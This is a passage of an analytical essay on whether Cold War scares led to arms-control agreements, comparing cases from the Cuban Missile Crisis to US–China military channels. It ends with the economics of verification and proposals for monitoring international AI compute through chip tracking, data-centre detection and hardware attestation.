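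If these interests were enough, similar agreements would have been likely even without the crisis. The offers of August and September 1962 are good evidence for this view, since they left the two sides divided only over underground tests. Moscow had also made large concessions before without a crisis like Cuba. On 10 May 1955, two years after Stalin's death, it suddenly accepted Western positions on the size of armed forces and the timing of nuclear disarmament, and became the first great power to propose a test ban.

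China's government later said that Moscow had told it on 25 August 1962 of an agreement with Washington not to pass nuclear weapons to other countries. If that is true, Khrushchev was willing to offend his largest ally to limit the spread of nuclear weapons in the same summer that he was secretly shipping missiles to Cuba. His interest in restraint was real, but it did not stop him from taking an enormous risk.

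This explanation cannot account for the timing, because fallout and the cost of the race were much the same in September 1962, when an agreement failed, as in July 1963, when one succeeded. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubted that public opinion alone would have brought about the treaty. It gave equal weight to the shock of Cuba and to Khrushchev's desperate need to spend less on arms and more on living standards. But Khrushchev approved a missile programme in 1963, which suggests that he wanted savings less badly than the essay claimed.

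The quarrel with China, by contrast, did change, and it reached a breaking point in July 1963, just as the test-ban talks opened. Once Khrushchev expected to lose China's friendship anyway, he had less reason to avoid offending it, and a treaty would help isolate it. The quarrel therefore explains the month of the agreement better than fear does. But the missile crisis had made the quarrel worse, since the Chinese accused Khrushchev of capitulating over Cuba, so the two causes are hard to separate.

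### The case for superiority and firmness

Many Americans drew the simpler lesson that strength had won in Cuba. According to an essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, Kennedy's generation had already learned from the 1940s that toughness against communism worked and that a country had to negotiate from strength. In 1962 the United States had far more missiles than the Soviet Union and controlled the sea around Cuba. Khrushchev withdrew, and the next year he signed a treaty close to an American draft.

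Much of this is true. Without the blockade and the threat of an invasion, Khrushchev would have had little reason to remove the missiles. But American superiority had not made him cautious before the crisis. It was even clearer in 1961, when the United States had ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and that year he threatened Berlin and resumed nuclear testing. Soviet weakness was also one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

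Washington was constrained too, despite its nuclear superiority. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), a study of Kennedy's advisers, finds that the possibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation strongly shaped their choices. Early in the crisis Kennedy told them, "We're going to take out those missiles". According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, urged him to open private channels to Khrushchev and Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, before any air strike. The settlement, which included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, was closer to Stevenson's advice than to the strike.

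Cohen overstates his case when he argues that the military balance hardly changed at the time Khrushchev's challenges stopped, since the American missile force was growing fast. Later events support him better. The Soviet Union had caught up by 1969, yet it attempted nothing on the scale of Cuba in those years. If American superiority had been the main reason for Soviet caution, the caution should have faded as the gap closed. Khrushchev's successors may have been more careful by temperament, but they had also lived through the missile crisis.

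### What the crisis added

Fear best explains why Khrushchev stopped making threats over Berlin and Cuba, but it explains the test ban less well. The treaty's terms came from existing interests and drafts, and the Soviet break with China helps explain its timing. Small reciprocal steps then led the two governments from one agreement to the next. They needed little trust in each other, because none of the agreements would have seriously harmed either side if the other had turned out to be hostile.

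People can neglect a long-standing interest for years because something more urgent always comes first. Osgood's psychological explanation was that people respond more strongly to immediate, concrete consequences than to remote, abstract ones, and before October 1962 nuclear war was remote. In 1983 he wrote that a major nuclear accident, with full television coverage, might be one of the most useful things that could happen.

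He also believed that anxiety makes people fall back on old habits just when they need new ideas. Both effects followed Cuba, when the two governments set up a hotline but also built missiles, their habitual response to feeling unsafe. Fear made restraint more urgent but did not determine what form it should take, so it mattered that diplomats had already written a treaty that needed no inspectors.

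The crisis also gave each leader evidence about the other. Kennedy and Khrushchev had long known that nuclear war would ruin both countries, but neither could be sure how much weight his rival gave to that. After October, each had seen the other step back and had read the other's alarm in private letters, which taught them something they could not have learned from fallout or military budgets. That knowledge matters a great deal in a stag hunt, where holding back benefits each side only if the other does so too.

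However, this evidence showed only that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war. It did not show what either would do with an advantage that seemed unlikely to cause one. By early 1964 Washington was proposing to freeze the missile forces while Moscow was still far behind, and Moscow had no reason to think that their shared fear had made inferiority safe.

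## Other crises and agreements compared

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the usual example of a scare that led to restraint. People seldom cite the scares that didn't, and they forget that rivals have also limited their weapons without being frightened into it. Studying only the successes can't show whether fear made the difference, because fear may have been just as strong where the race continued. The table below compares three more apparent successes with four failures, three agreements that followed no acute shock, and three cases between the United States and China.

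| Group | Shock | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, then agreement | Collision of American and Soviet destroyers, May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, May 1972 | 5 years |
| | War scare, November 1983 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, December 1987 | 4 years |
| | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on notifying nuclear accidents, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Shock, then failure or a faster race | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Baruch Plan, June 1946; Soviet bomb, August 1949 | 10 months; 4 years |
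| | Sputnik, October 1957 | Faster American missile and space programmes | Months |
| | Loss of a U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1 May 1960 | Collapse of the Paris summit | 2 weeks |
| | Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, May 1998 | Lahore Declaration, February 1999; Kargil war, from May 1999 | 9 months; 1 year |
| Agreement without an acute shock | None | Washington Naval Treaty, February 1922 | – |
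| | None | Biological Weapons Convention, April 1972 | – |
| | None | Limits on strategic arms, May 1972 | – |
| United States and China | Kitty Hawk encounter, October 1994 | Maritime consultation agreement, January 1998 | 3 years |
| | Aircraft collision, April 2001 | Suspension of military contacts; rules for aircraft, September 2015 | At once; 14 years |
| | Balloon affair, February 2023 | Military channels restored from November 2023 | 9 months |

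### Collisions at sea

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the early Cold War. David Winkler's history, *Incidents at Sea*, lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to a review by Bogart. On 10 May 1967 the USS Walker and a Soviet destroyer collided in the Sea of Japan (Streifer and Sabitov, *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, 2020). Washington proposed talks in 1968. Moscow put them off, then unexpectedly accepted in late 1970.

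US and Soviet naval officers wrote the incidents-at-sea agreement in two sessions of nine days each, according to the encyclopedia article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Ships must stay clear of each other and may not aim guns at each other or shine searchlights on each other's bridges. The two navies meet every year to review complaints.

*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) concludes that fear of escalation was probably the main reason Moscow accepted the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In 1970 the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, and an incident among fleets that size could have drawn in nearby ships before either government could stop it. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that the admirals did not trust some of their young captains to handle such encounters. By then the Soviet Union also had intelligence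 ships off the American coasts, so both sides' crews were exposed to harassment. Relations were also improving, and the two governments signed the agreement at the same Moscow summit as the first limits on strategic arms.

Deadlier incidents had not led to an agreement. By one account, the United States lost more than 200 airmen in clashes with Soviet forces between 1945 and 1960. Redden and Saunders explain that these clashes were unlikely to spread because they involved a few aircraft in known places, with pilots under constant orders from the ground. Governments apparently responded more to the risk of escalation than to the number of deaths.

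The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. That is a fair description of the wider rivalry, but the two navies wanted a safer form of confrontation. The rules worked less well where the two sides disagreed about whether a ship had any right to be where it was. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

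### The disputed scare of 1983

In Able Archer 83, an exercise held from 2 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to the familiar story, Soviet leaders thought it was cover for a real attack and nearly struck first, and learning of this shook President Ronald Reagan and turned him towards arms control.

The best evidence for the story concerns the Soviet armed forces. In 1989 Leonard Perroots, the retiring head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that included preparations to use nuclear weapons immediately. A presidential advisory board followed up with more than 75 interviews and reported in 1990 that there was "little doubt" the Soviets had been genuinely worried, according to documents the National Security Archive published in 2025.

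In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles used Soviet-bloc archives and reached the opposite conclusion. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters had reported that the alliance was not preparing for war. The Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons, when a frightened government would have been most watchful.

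The two accounts partly concern different people. Air force units in Central Europe may have been nervous while the leaders in Moscow were not, and only the leaders could have changed Soviet policy. Miles has the better evidence about the leaders. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, did fear an accidental war, but he had already told Averell Harriman so in June, five months before the exercise.

The scare could still have had an effect through Reagan, who wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech. But the two sides were not close to a treaty. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the missile talks in Geneva in late November, when West Germany approved the deployment of new American missiles, and they stayed away until 1985.

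According to Granieri's *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, the eventual treaty also grew out of the "zero option", Reagan's November 1981 proposal to remove all such missiles. Granieri thinks Reagan had always meant to build up American forces and then negotiate reductions. Beth Fischer, whose 1997 book argued that Reagan changed course after the scare, has since revised her view substantially. Granieri places the opening for a deal in 1986 and 1987, when political trouble at home made Reagan want a success and Gorbachev was under pressure to compromise.

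The treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles and broke new ground in verification, according to the National Security Archive (2019). It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew over alleged Russian violations. The scare may explain the softer tone of Reagan's speech in early 1984, but it does not explain the treaty well. The treaty came four years after the exercise, with a new Soviet leader, on terms first proposed two years before the exercise.

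### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced an accident only on 28 April, after fallout had set off radiation alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden. By 26 September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to tell others at once about a civil nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders.

They could move so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines in 1985. They also gave up little by accepting the duty, since Chernobyl had shown that neighbours would detect a large release anyway. The Soviet government was plainly to blame and had embarrassed itself, which might have made it defensive. But the new duty applied to everyone, and accepting it let Gorbachev show that he was breaking with Soviet secrecy.

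The convention is weaker than its quick adoption suggests. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and states face no penalty for failing to report an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident there was the source, and no government reported one.

Gorbachev later said that Chernobyl had shown him what nuclear war would mean. The accident may have strengthened his commitment to disarmament, but he was already committed to it, having proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in January 1986.

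### Hiroshima and Sputnik

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed the danger of a technology as plainly as any event has. Ten months later the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. No state could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

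The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order, destroying the bombs first and working out controls afterwards, which would have required Washington to disarm before it could check on anyone. The American plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and stop its own research while Washington was still armed. A United Nations commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union abstained and the plan was never carried out.

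Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The bombing persuaded him that he could not do without the weapon, although it convinced many scientists of the need for international control. The United States began a new series of tests at Bikini atoll 17 days after Baruch spoke.

Sputnik, the first satellite, had a similar effect on Americans in October 1957, because the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead to the United States. The United States was ahead in missiles, as American Heritage points out, but Congress, the press and Senator Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Within a year Washington had created NASA, reorganised military research and sped up its missile programmes.

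The scares of October 1962 revealed a danger that neither side controlled, but Sputnik revealed a rival's strength, and a government that believes it is losing will naturally try to catch up. The mistaken belief that the United States was losing also caused trouble later. Eisenhower had stopped authorising U-2 flights over the Soviet Union in March 1958, according to JSTOR Daily's *Unforgettable Fire*, and he resumed them partly to find out how many missiles the Soviets really had.

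### The U-2 and humiliation

The Soviet Union shot down one of those flights over the Urals on 1 May 1960, two weeks before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris with the leaders of Britain and France. The agenda included Berlin and a possible test ban. Eisenhower had long been uneasy about the flights, but he approved this one because the military and the CIA insisted on it and assured him it would not harm the summit (Dickinson College, 2020).

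Khrushchev at first gave Eisenhower a way to avoid blame by accusing hard-liners in Washington and suggesting that the president had probably not known about the U-2 flight (Time's *The Fellow Traveler*). Eisenhower then took personal responsibility, and his secretary of state implied that the flights would continue. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology. When he did not get one, he broke off the summit and cancelled Eisenhower's invitation to visit Russia (CQ Almanac's *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* (1960)).

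The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart attributes Khrushchev's reaction to humiliation, which she defines as an emotional response to an undeserved loss of status in others' eyes. Khrushchev had known about the U-2 flights for four years and kept quiet because he couldn't stop them. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue* summarizes her as arguing that he would have kept pursuing better relations even after the shootdown if Eisenhower had not paraded American spying in public.

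In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, Barnhart (2020) argues that states humiliated in this way are more likely to become aggressive and to seek advanced weapons. In her statistics, states that had lost a war were 42 per cent more likely to start a conflict in the next ten years than states that had not. She also attributes the Soviet nuclear build-up after 1962 to the retreat from Cuba.

Reviewers praised Barnhart's book, but Michael Masterson notes in *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) that she chose her historical cases because conflict had followed. These cases illustrate her theory but don't test it, since similar states may have been humiliated and still avoided conflict. Losing a war also changes a country's economy, politics and army, any of which could lead to another conflict.

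The summit might have failed anyway, since the two sides were far apart on Berlin and Khrushchev may have wanted an excuse to keep the popular Eisenhower away from Moscow. Still, the U-2 that strayed over Siberia in October 1962 supports Barnhart. Eisenhower had defended the 1960 flight, which was policy. The 1962 flight was an accident, and Kennedy treated it as one and expressed regret. The settlement went ahead, even though the moment was far more dangerous.

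### Lahore and Kargil

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within weeks of each other in May 1998. The following February the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took a bus across the border to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif, in Lahore. They promised to warn each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents. Because of what happened afterward, the case is not a clear example of a shock leading to restraint.

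In May 1999, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain positions on its side of the line that divides Kashmir, and the two countries fought a war around Kargil until July. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, had planned the operation, and how much Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif knew about it is disputed. Musharraf overthrew Sharif in October.

The generals seem to have learned that nuclear weapons made it safer to seize a little territory, since India would hesitate to start a larger war. Khrushchev appears to have reasoned similarly before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The tests had shown that the weapons worked, but neither government had yet come close to losing control of them.

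Some of the commitments India and Pakistan made at Lahore survived. The two countries signed a formal agreement on missile tests in 2005 and another on nuclear accidents in 2007. But in March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly acknowledge the mistake for two days. Pakistan complained that nobody had used the military hotline.

### Limits without a scare

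In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, built or under construction. Three months later the naval powers fixed their battleship fleets in the ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The First World War had made people weary of arms races, but the signatories agreed to the treaty to save money, not because of a crisis between them. Congress did not want to pay for the ships under construction, Britain was in debt, and Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget.

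The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not need inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The American delegation was reading Japan's coded telegrams and knew how far Japan would give way. The powers continued to compete in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Many Japanese officers resented being allowed fewer battleships than the United States or Britain, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty held back battleship building for about 14 years.

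The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 grew out of the US decision in 1969 to give up such weapons unilaterally. President Richard Nixon's advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons but could give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The closest event to a shock was an accident in Utah in 1968, when nerve gas, a chemical weapon, apparently killed thousands of sheep. Britain already had a draft treaty.

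The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union began to break it almost at once. From the early 1970s it built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, said that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had stopped. They had no way to check, so the American decision to give up biological weapons did not reassure them.

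The 1972 limits on strategic arms came from a change in the military balance. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in early 1964, when it was far behind, but talks began in November 1969, once it had caught up. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily refused to give up missile defences, telling Robert McNamara that "defense is moral", but in 1972 his government accepted strict limits on them.

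The agreements also froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and the two arsenals of strategic warheads roughly doubled over the following decade.

### Channels between Washington and Beijing

In October 1994 the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk came across a Chinese nuclear submarine in the Yellow Sea. American aircraft tracked the submarine for three days, and China sent fighters. Nobody was hurt, but a Chinese official reportedly warned an American attaché that next time China's forces would have orders to shoot. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for their officers to meet and discuss safety.

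This looks like a small version of the American–Soviet story, but politics affected the timing just as much. A serious crisis over Taiwan came in between, and the agreement followed when relations had recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* describes contacts as close in 1997 and 1998. The agreement is also much vaguer than the 1972 one and has no detailed rules for ships that meet. Redden and Saunders find that the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the political dispute behind the encounters.

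That dispute concerns American surveillance near the Chinese coast. Most countries regard these waters as open to foreign navies, but China considers the missions hostile and illegal. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. In the first hours American officials could not get anyone in Beijing to answer their calls. China held the 24 Americans aboard the plane for 11 days, until Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" for the loss. The two governments then suspended military contacts for more than a year.

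Similar encounters continued. Chinese vessels harassed the survey ship USNS Impeccable in 2009, and one nearly collided with the cruiser USS Cowpens in 2013. The two militaries agreed on rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. Even so, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in the two years to the autumn of 2023, more than in the previous decade.

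The pattern of 2001 was repeated on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had already cut several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to restore them in November 2023. American officials then reported far fewer dangerous intercepts. The written rules had not changed, so an instruction from the top had apparently reduced intercepts more than eight years of agreed procedures had.

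The channels have worked on at least one important occasion. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Intelligence had suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and China took the calls because it wanted reassurance.

In 2001 and 2023 Beijing saw itself as the injured party and had less reason to answer American calls. Redden and Saunders argue that China uses the risk of an accident to discourage American surveillance. A hotline that made such accidents less dangerous would weaken that pressure. Chinese officers also expected any incident to stay limited. One told American counterparts that China valued its people's safety, but "we care about national security more". More equipment or better procedures would not solve this problem, because China gains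 something by not answering.

### What separates successes from failures

Rivals accept restraint more easily when they share the blame. Both navies had behaved recklessly before 1972, so neither had to admit fault to accept the rules. In 1960, 2001 and 2023, one side demanded an apology or defended its conduct, and the two sides quarrelled over who was in the wrong. Chernobyl is the exception, since the Soviet Union alone was responsible. But it had also suffered most, and the rule other governments asked it to accept bound them too.

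Parity matters most for limits on weapons. After Hiroshima, the United States had a monopoly, and no order of steps toward limits felt safe to both sides. The clearest evidence is that the Soviet Union rejected limits in 1964 but accepted similar ones in 1972, when the nuclear balance was more even. Rivals need not be equal in everything, however. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, and in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Redden and Saunders predicted in 2012 that China would become more interested in rules for military encounters over the next 10 to 15 years, as its navy spread out and became exposed to harassment. China's intercepts of US aircraft in 2021–23 suggest that exposure alone was not enough.

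Having a draft agreement ready saves time. Negotiators had one before the Cuban Missile Crisis and before Chernobyl, and the zero option served as one before the war scare. But a draft does not make rivals willing to agree. Baruch also had a detailed American study to work from, and his plan still failed.

Leaders do not have to be politically secure at home to accept restraint, although it probably helps if they control their armed forces. Reagan was politically weakened when he signed the INF Treaty, but his record as an anti-communist protected him from charges of being soft. Sharif did not control Pakistan's armed forces. Gorbachev increased his control over the Soviet military in May 1987, after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square. He used this embarrassing failure of Soviet air defences to dismiss his defence minister and other officers, some of whom disliked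 his arms-control policy, and the dismissals removed obstacles to the treaty.

Verification affects how long an agreement lasts more than whether rivals sign it. States readily signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had no verification system and failed to stop the Soviet Union, its largest violator. Under the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships' captains could see for themselves whether the other side was following the rules, and those rules have lasted more than 50 years.

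The agreements also differ in what they require. After shocks, governments mostly agreed on conduct and communication, such as how ships should operate or when to report an accident. They limited weapons in 1922 and 1972 without an acute scare, because of cost, parity or low military value. The 1987 treaty is the main exception in the table because it limited weapons after a scare, but its connection with that scare is the most doubtful. The 1963 test ban falls somewhere between rules of conduct and limits on weapons.

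### How much so few cases can show

Counting Cuba, the table and the preceding crisis include 11 shocks. Five were followed by a new agreement that lasted at least several years. If these were a random sample, the usual margin of error would put the true share anywhere between 17 and 77 per cent. They are not, so the uncertainty is greater. Revising one case can also change the result, as Miles observes about nuclear close calls in general. If there was no real war scare in 1983, the count becomes four out of ten.

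The cases are not independent either. The same leaders signed the naval rules and the strategic arms limits within two days of each other in May 1972, and Gorbachev was involved in both successes of the 1980s. Each of the five conditions can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations. There are far fewer cases than that, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one condition.

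Shocks are also easy to pair with agreements after the fact. Between 1963 and 1979 Washington and Moscow never went more than about four years without signing something on arms or nuclear risk, so any scare in those years would eventually appear to have led to an agreement. Few people remember the false alarm of November 1979, because it led to no agreement. A training tape caused American warning computers to show a massive Soviet attack, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter about the danger. Within weeks Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the latest strategic arms treaty.

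This evidence supports negative conclusions better than positive ones. Several shocks did not lead to restraint, so a shock does not reliably produce it. Nor is a shock necessary, since three agreements were reached without one. The claim that shocks help when rivals share the blame and already have a draft agreement is reasonable, because it fits most of the cases and has a plausible mechanism, but the cases do not establish it as a general rule.

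## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Two frightened governments can have a draft agreement and still not sign it, as the 1963 dispute over the number of inspections showed. This is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat, which a government could remove by letting its rival's inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do so because inspectors learn more than they came to check. For example, a team that confirms a base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

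### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

In their model, one state could secretly arm, and its rival would respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. An agreement saves both states the cost of that contest, and part of the saving can reward the state that holds back. Let d be the chance that monitors detect an attempt to arm in a given period. Leaving out a small adjustment for the lower value of future payoffs, an agreement must meet two conditions:

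- **Transparency:** [λ + (1 − λ)d] × S ≥ λG − k. On the left is S, the reward the state would lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. It comes to light if the attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, or if monitors catch it first. On the right is the expected gain from cheating, where G is the value of the new weapon and k is the cost of the attempt.
- **Security:** W(d) + R ≤ V. W(d) is what the monitoring state could get by turning on its rival, and it rises with d because closer monitoring reveals more weaknesses. R is what the monitored state could get by expelling the monitors and arming openly. V is everything the two states have to share under the agreement.

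The transparency condition sets a minimum for d and the security condition sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

Suppose two states have 100 to share, and without an agreement the monitoring state expects 50, the other expects 40, and the contest wastes 10. The other state can try to arm, which uses up 0.5 and has a 10 per cent chance of raising its payoff from 40 to 70. Monitors then need at least a 17 per cent chance of catching each attempt. The other state could also expel the monitors and arm openly, which is worth 42.5 to it, so the monitoring state must not be able to get more than 57.5 by exploiting what it learns. If each 10 percentage points of detection add 2 to the monitoring state's original 50, the chance of detection can be as high as 37.5 per cent, and the two can agree. If they add 6, the limit is 12.5 per cent, which is below the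 17 per cent needed, so no agreement is possible.

If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, two states could monitor each other as closely as they needed. Coe and Vaynman show that they could then always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. A way of checking compliance that reveals only compliance would therefore be extremely valuable, and much of the research on verifying AI agreements is a search for one.

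### Palaces, empty stores and missile plants

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

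Between the world wars, the powers that had limited their battleships without inspectors also considered limits on armies and air forces. Those limits needed closer checks, since a country could turn airliners into bombers and call up trained reservists. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

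The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles show how changing the inspection method can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret plants. In the second round, it proposed inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving the plant but would not reveal the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

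Coe and Vaynman also argue that the 1972 missile limits succeeded where the 1964 freeze failed because satellites had become good enough to check them. Soviet nuclear parity with the United States would also explain the change, and this one comparison isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The archives show that officials worried about the trade-off in nearly every Cold War negotiation. This is good evidence that the trade-off matters but weaker evidence that it decided the outcomes, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also object to inspectors.

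### Where AI falls on the dual-use scales

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies to AI two scales developed by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Low distinguishability increases the monitoring needed to detect a violation, because the violation looks like ordinary business. States will also accept less monitoring when integration is high, because an inspector would see so much else.

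| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: best prospects for limits | Warships: limits with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since the 1970s: almost no limits |

Nuclear power plants and bomb programmes use much of the same equipment, but governments accept inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. Satellites became the hardest case for arms control over time. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs that American intelligence could tell apart. Later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both sides' armed forces depended on satellites for navigation and targeting. Three rounds of talks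 on anti-satellite weapons failed.

AI as a whole belongs in the bottom right of the table, because its civilian and military uses may differ only in what the user asks the model to do. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

Hardware is easier to check. A large training cluster is physical, draws a great deal of power and contains chips from a few suppliers. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore start with compute, even though governments care about what the models can do. But Daley points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Outsiders can identify the cluster but can't tell what it is used for.

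### Counting chips

Any agreement based on compute involves three tasks, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Monitors must follow new chips from the factory, find the chips that already exist, and make sure that the machines they know about do only what the agreement allows.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these plants could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. They would need similar access in China, which increasingly uses its own chips.

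Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even a complete count would show only how much computing a country could do, not what it was computing.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

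Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

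Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. The number of candidate sites grows quickly below that size. These figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The two rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

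Inside a known data centre, inspectors can count the chips, see how they are connected, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that machines are switched off. Governments could arrange this with existing methods, since nuclear inspectors do similar work. But inspectors cannot tell from watching a rack of processors whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A visit also reveals information unrelated to compliance, such as how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that they can admit inspectors later.

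### Reporting built into the hardware

To learn what the machines are computing, monitors need records from the hardware itself. Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues propose to use it as follows:

1. While a data centre works, its chips produce cryptographic commitments. These are short codes that fix what the data and programs were without revealing them.
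2. The owner later sends the actual records to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and can both inspect.
3. Machines there check that the records match the codes, so the owner cannot substitute an innocent version.
4. They test the records against the agreed rules, and only the verdict leaves the building.

This lets a rival check computing without learning secrets, as the sensor did for missiles. If it worked perfectly, the security condition would no longer limit how closely a rival could check.

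New monitoring functions built into chips would be slower to introduce and harder to trust. The new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the total. A government would also have to believe that its rival had hidden nothing in them, and nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

The alternative is to put separate devices on the network cables to record the traffic between machines. Engineers could build these, perhaps within months, using older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. The cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown.

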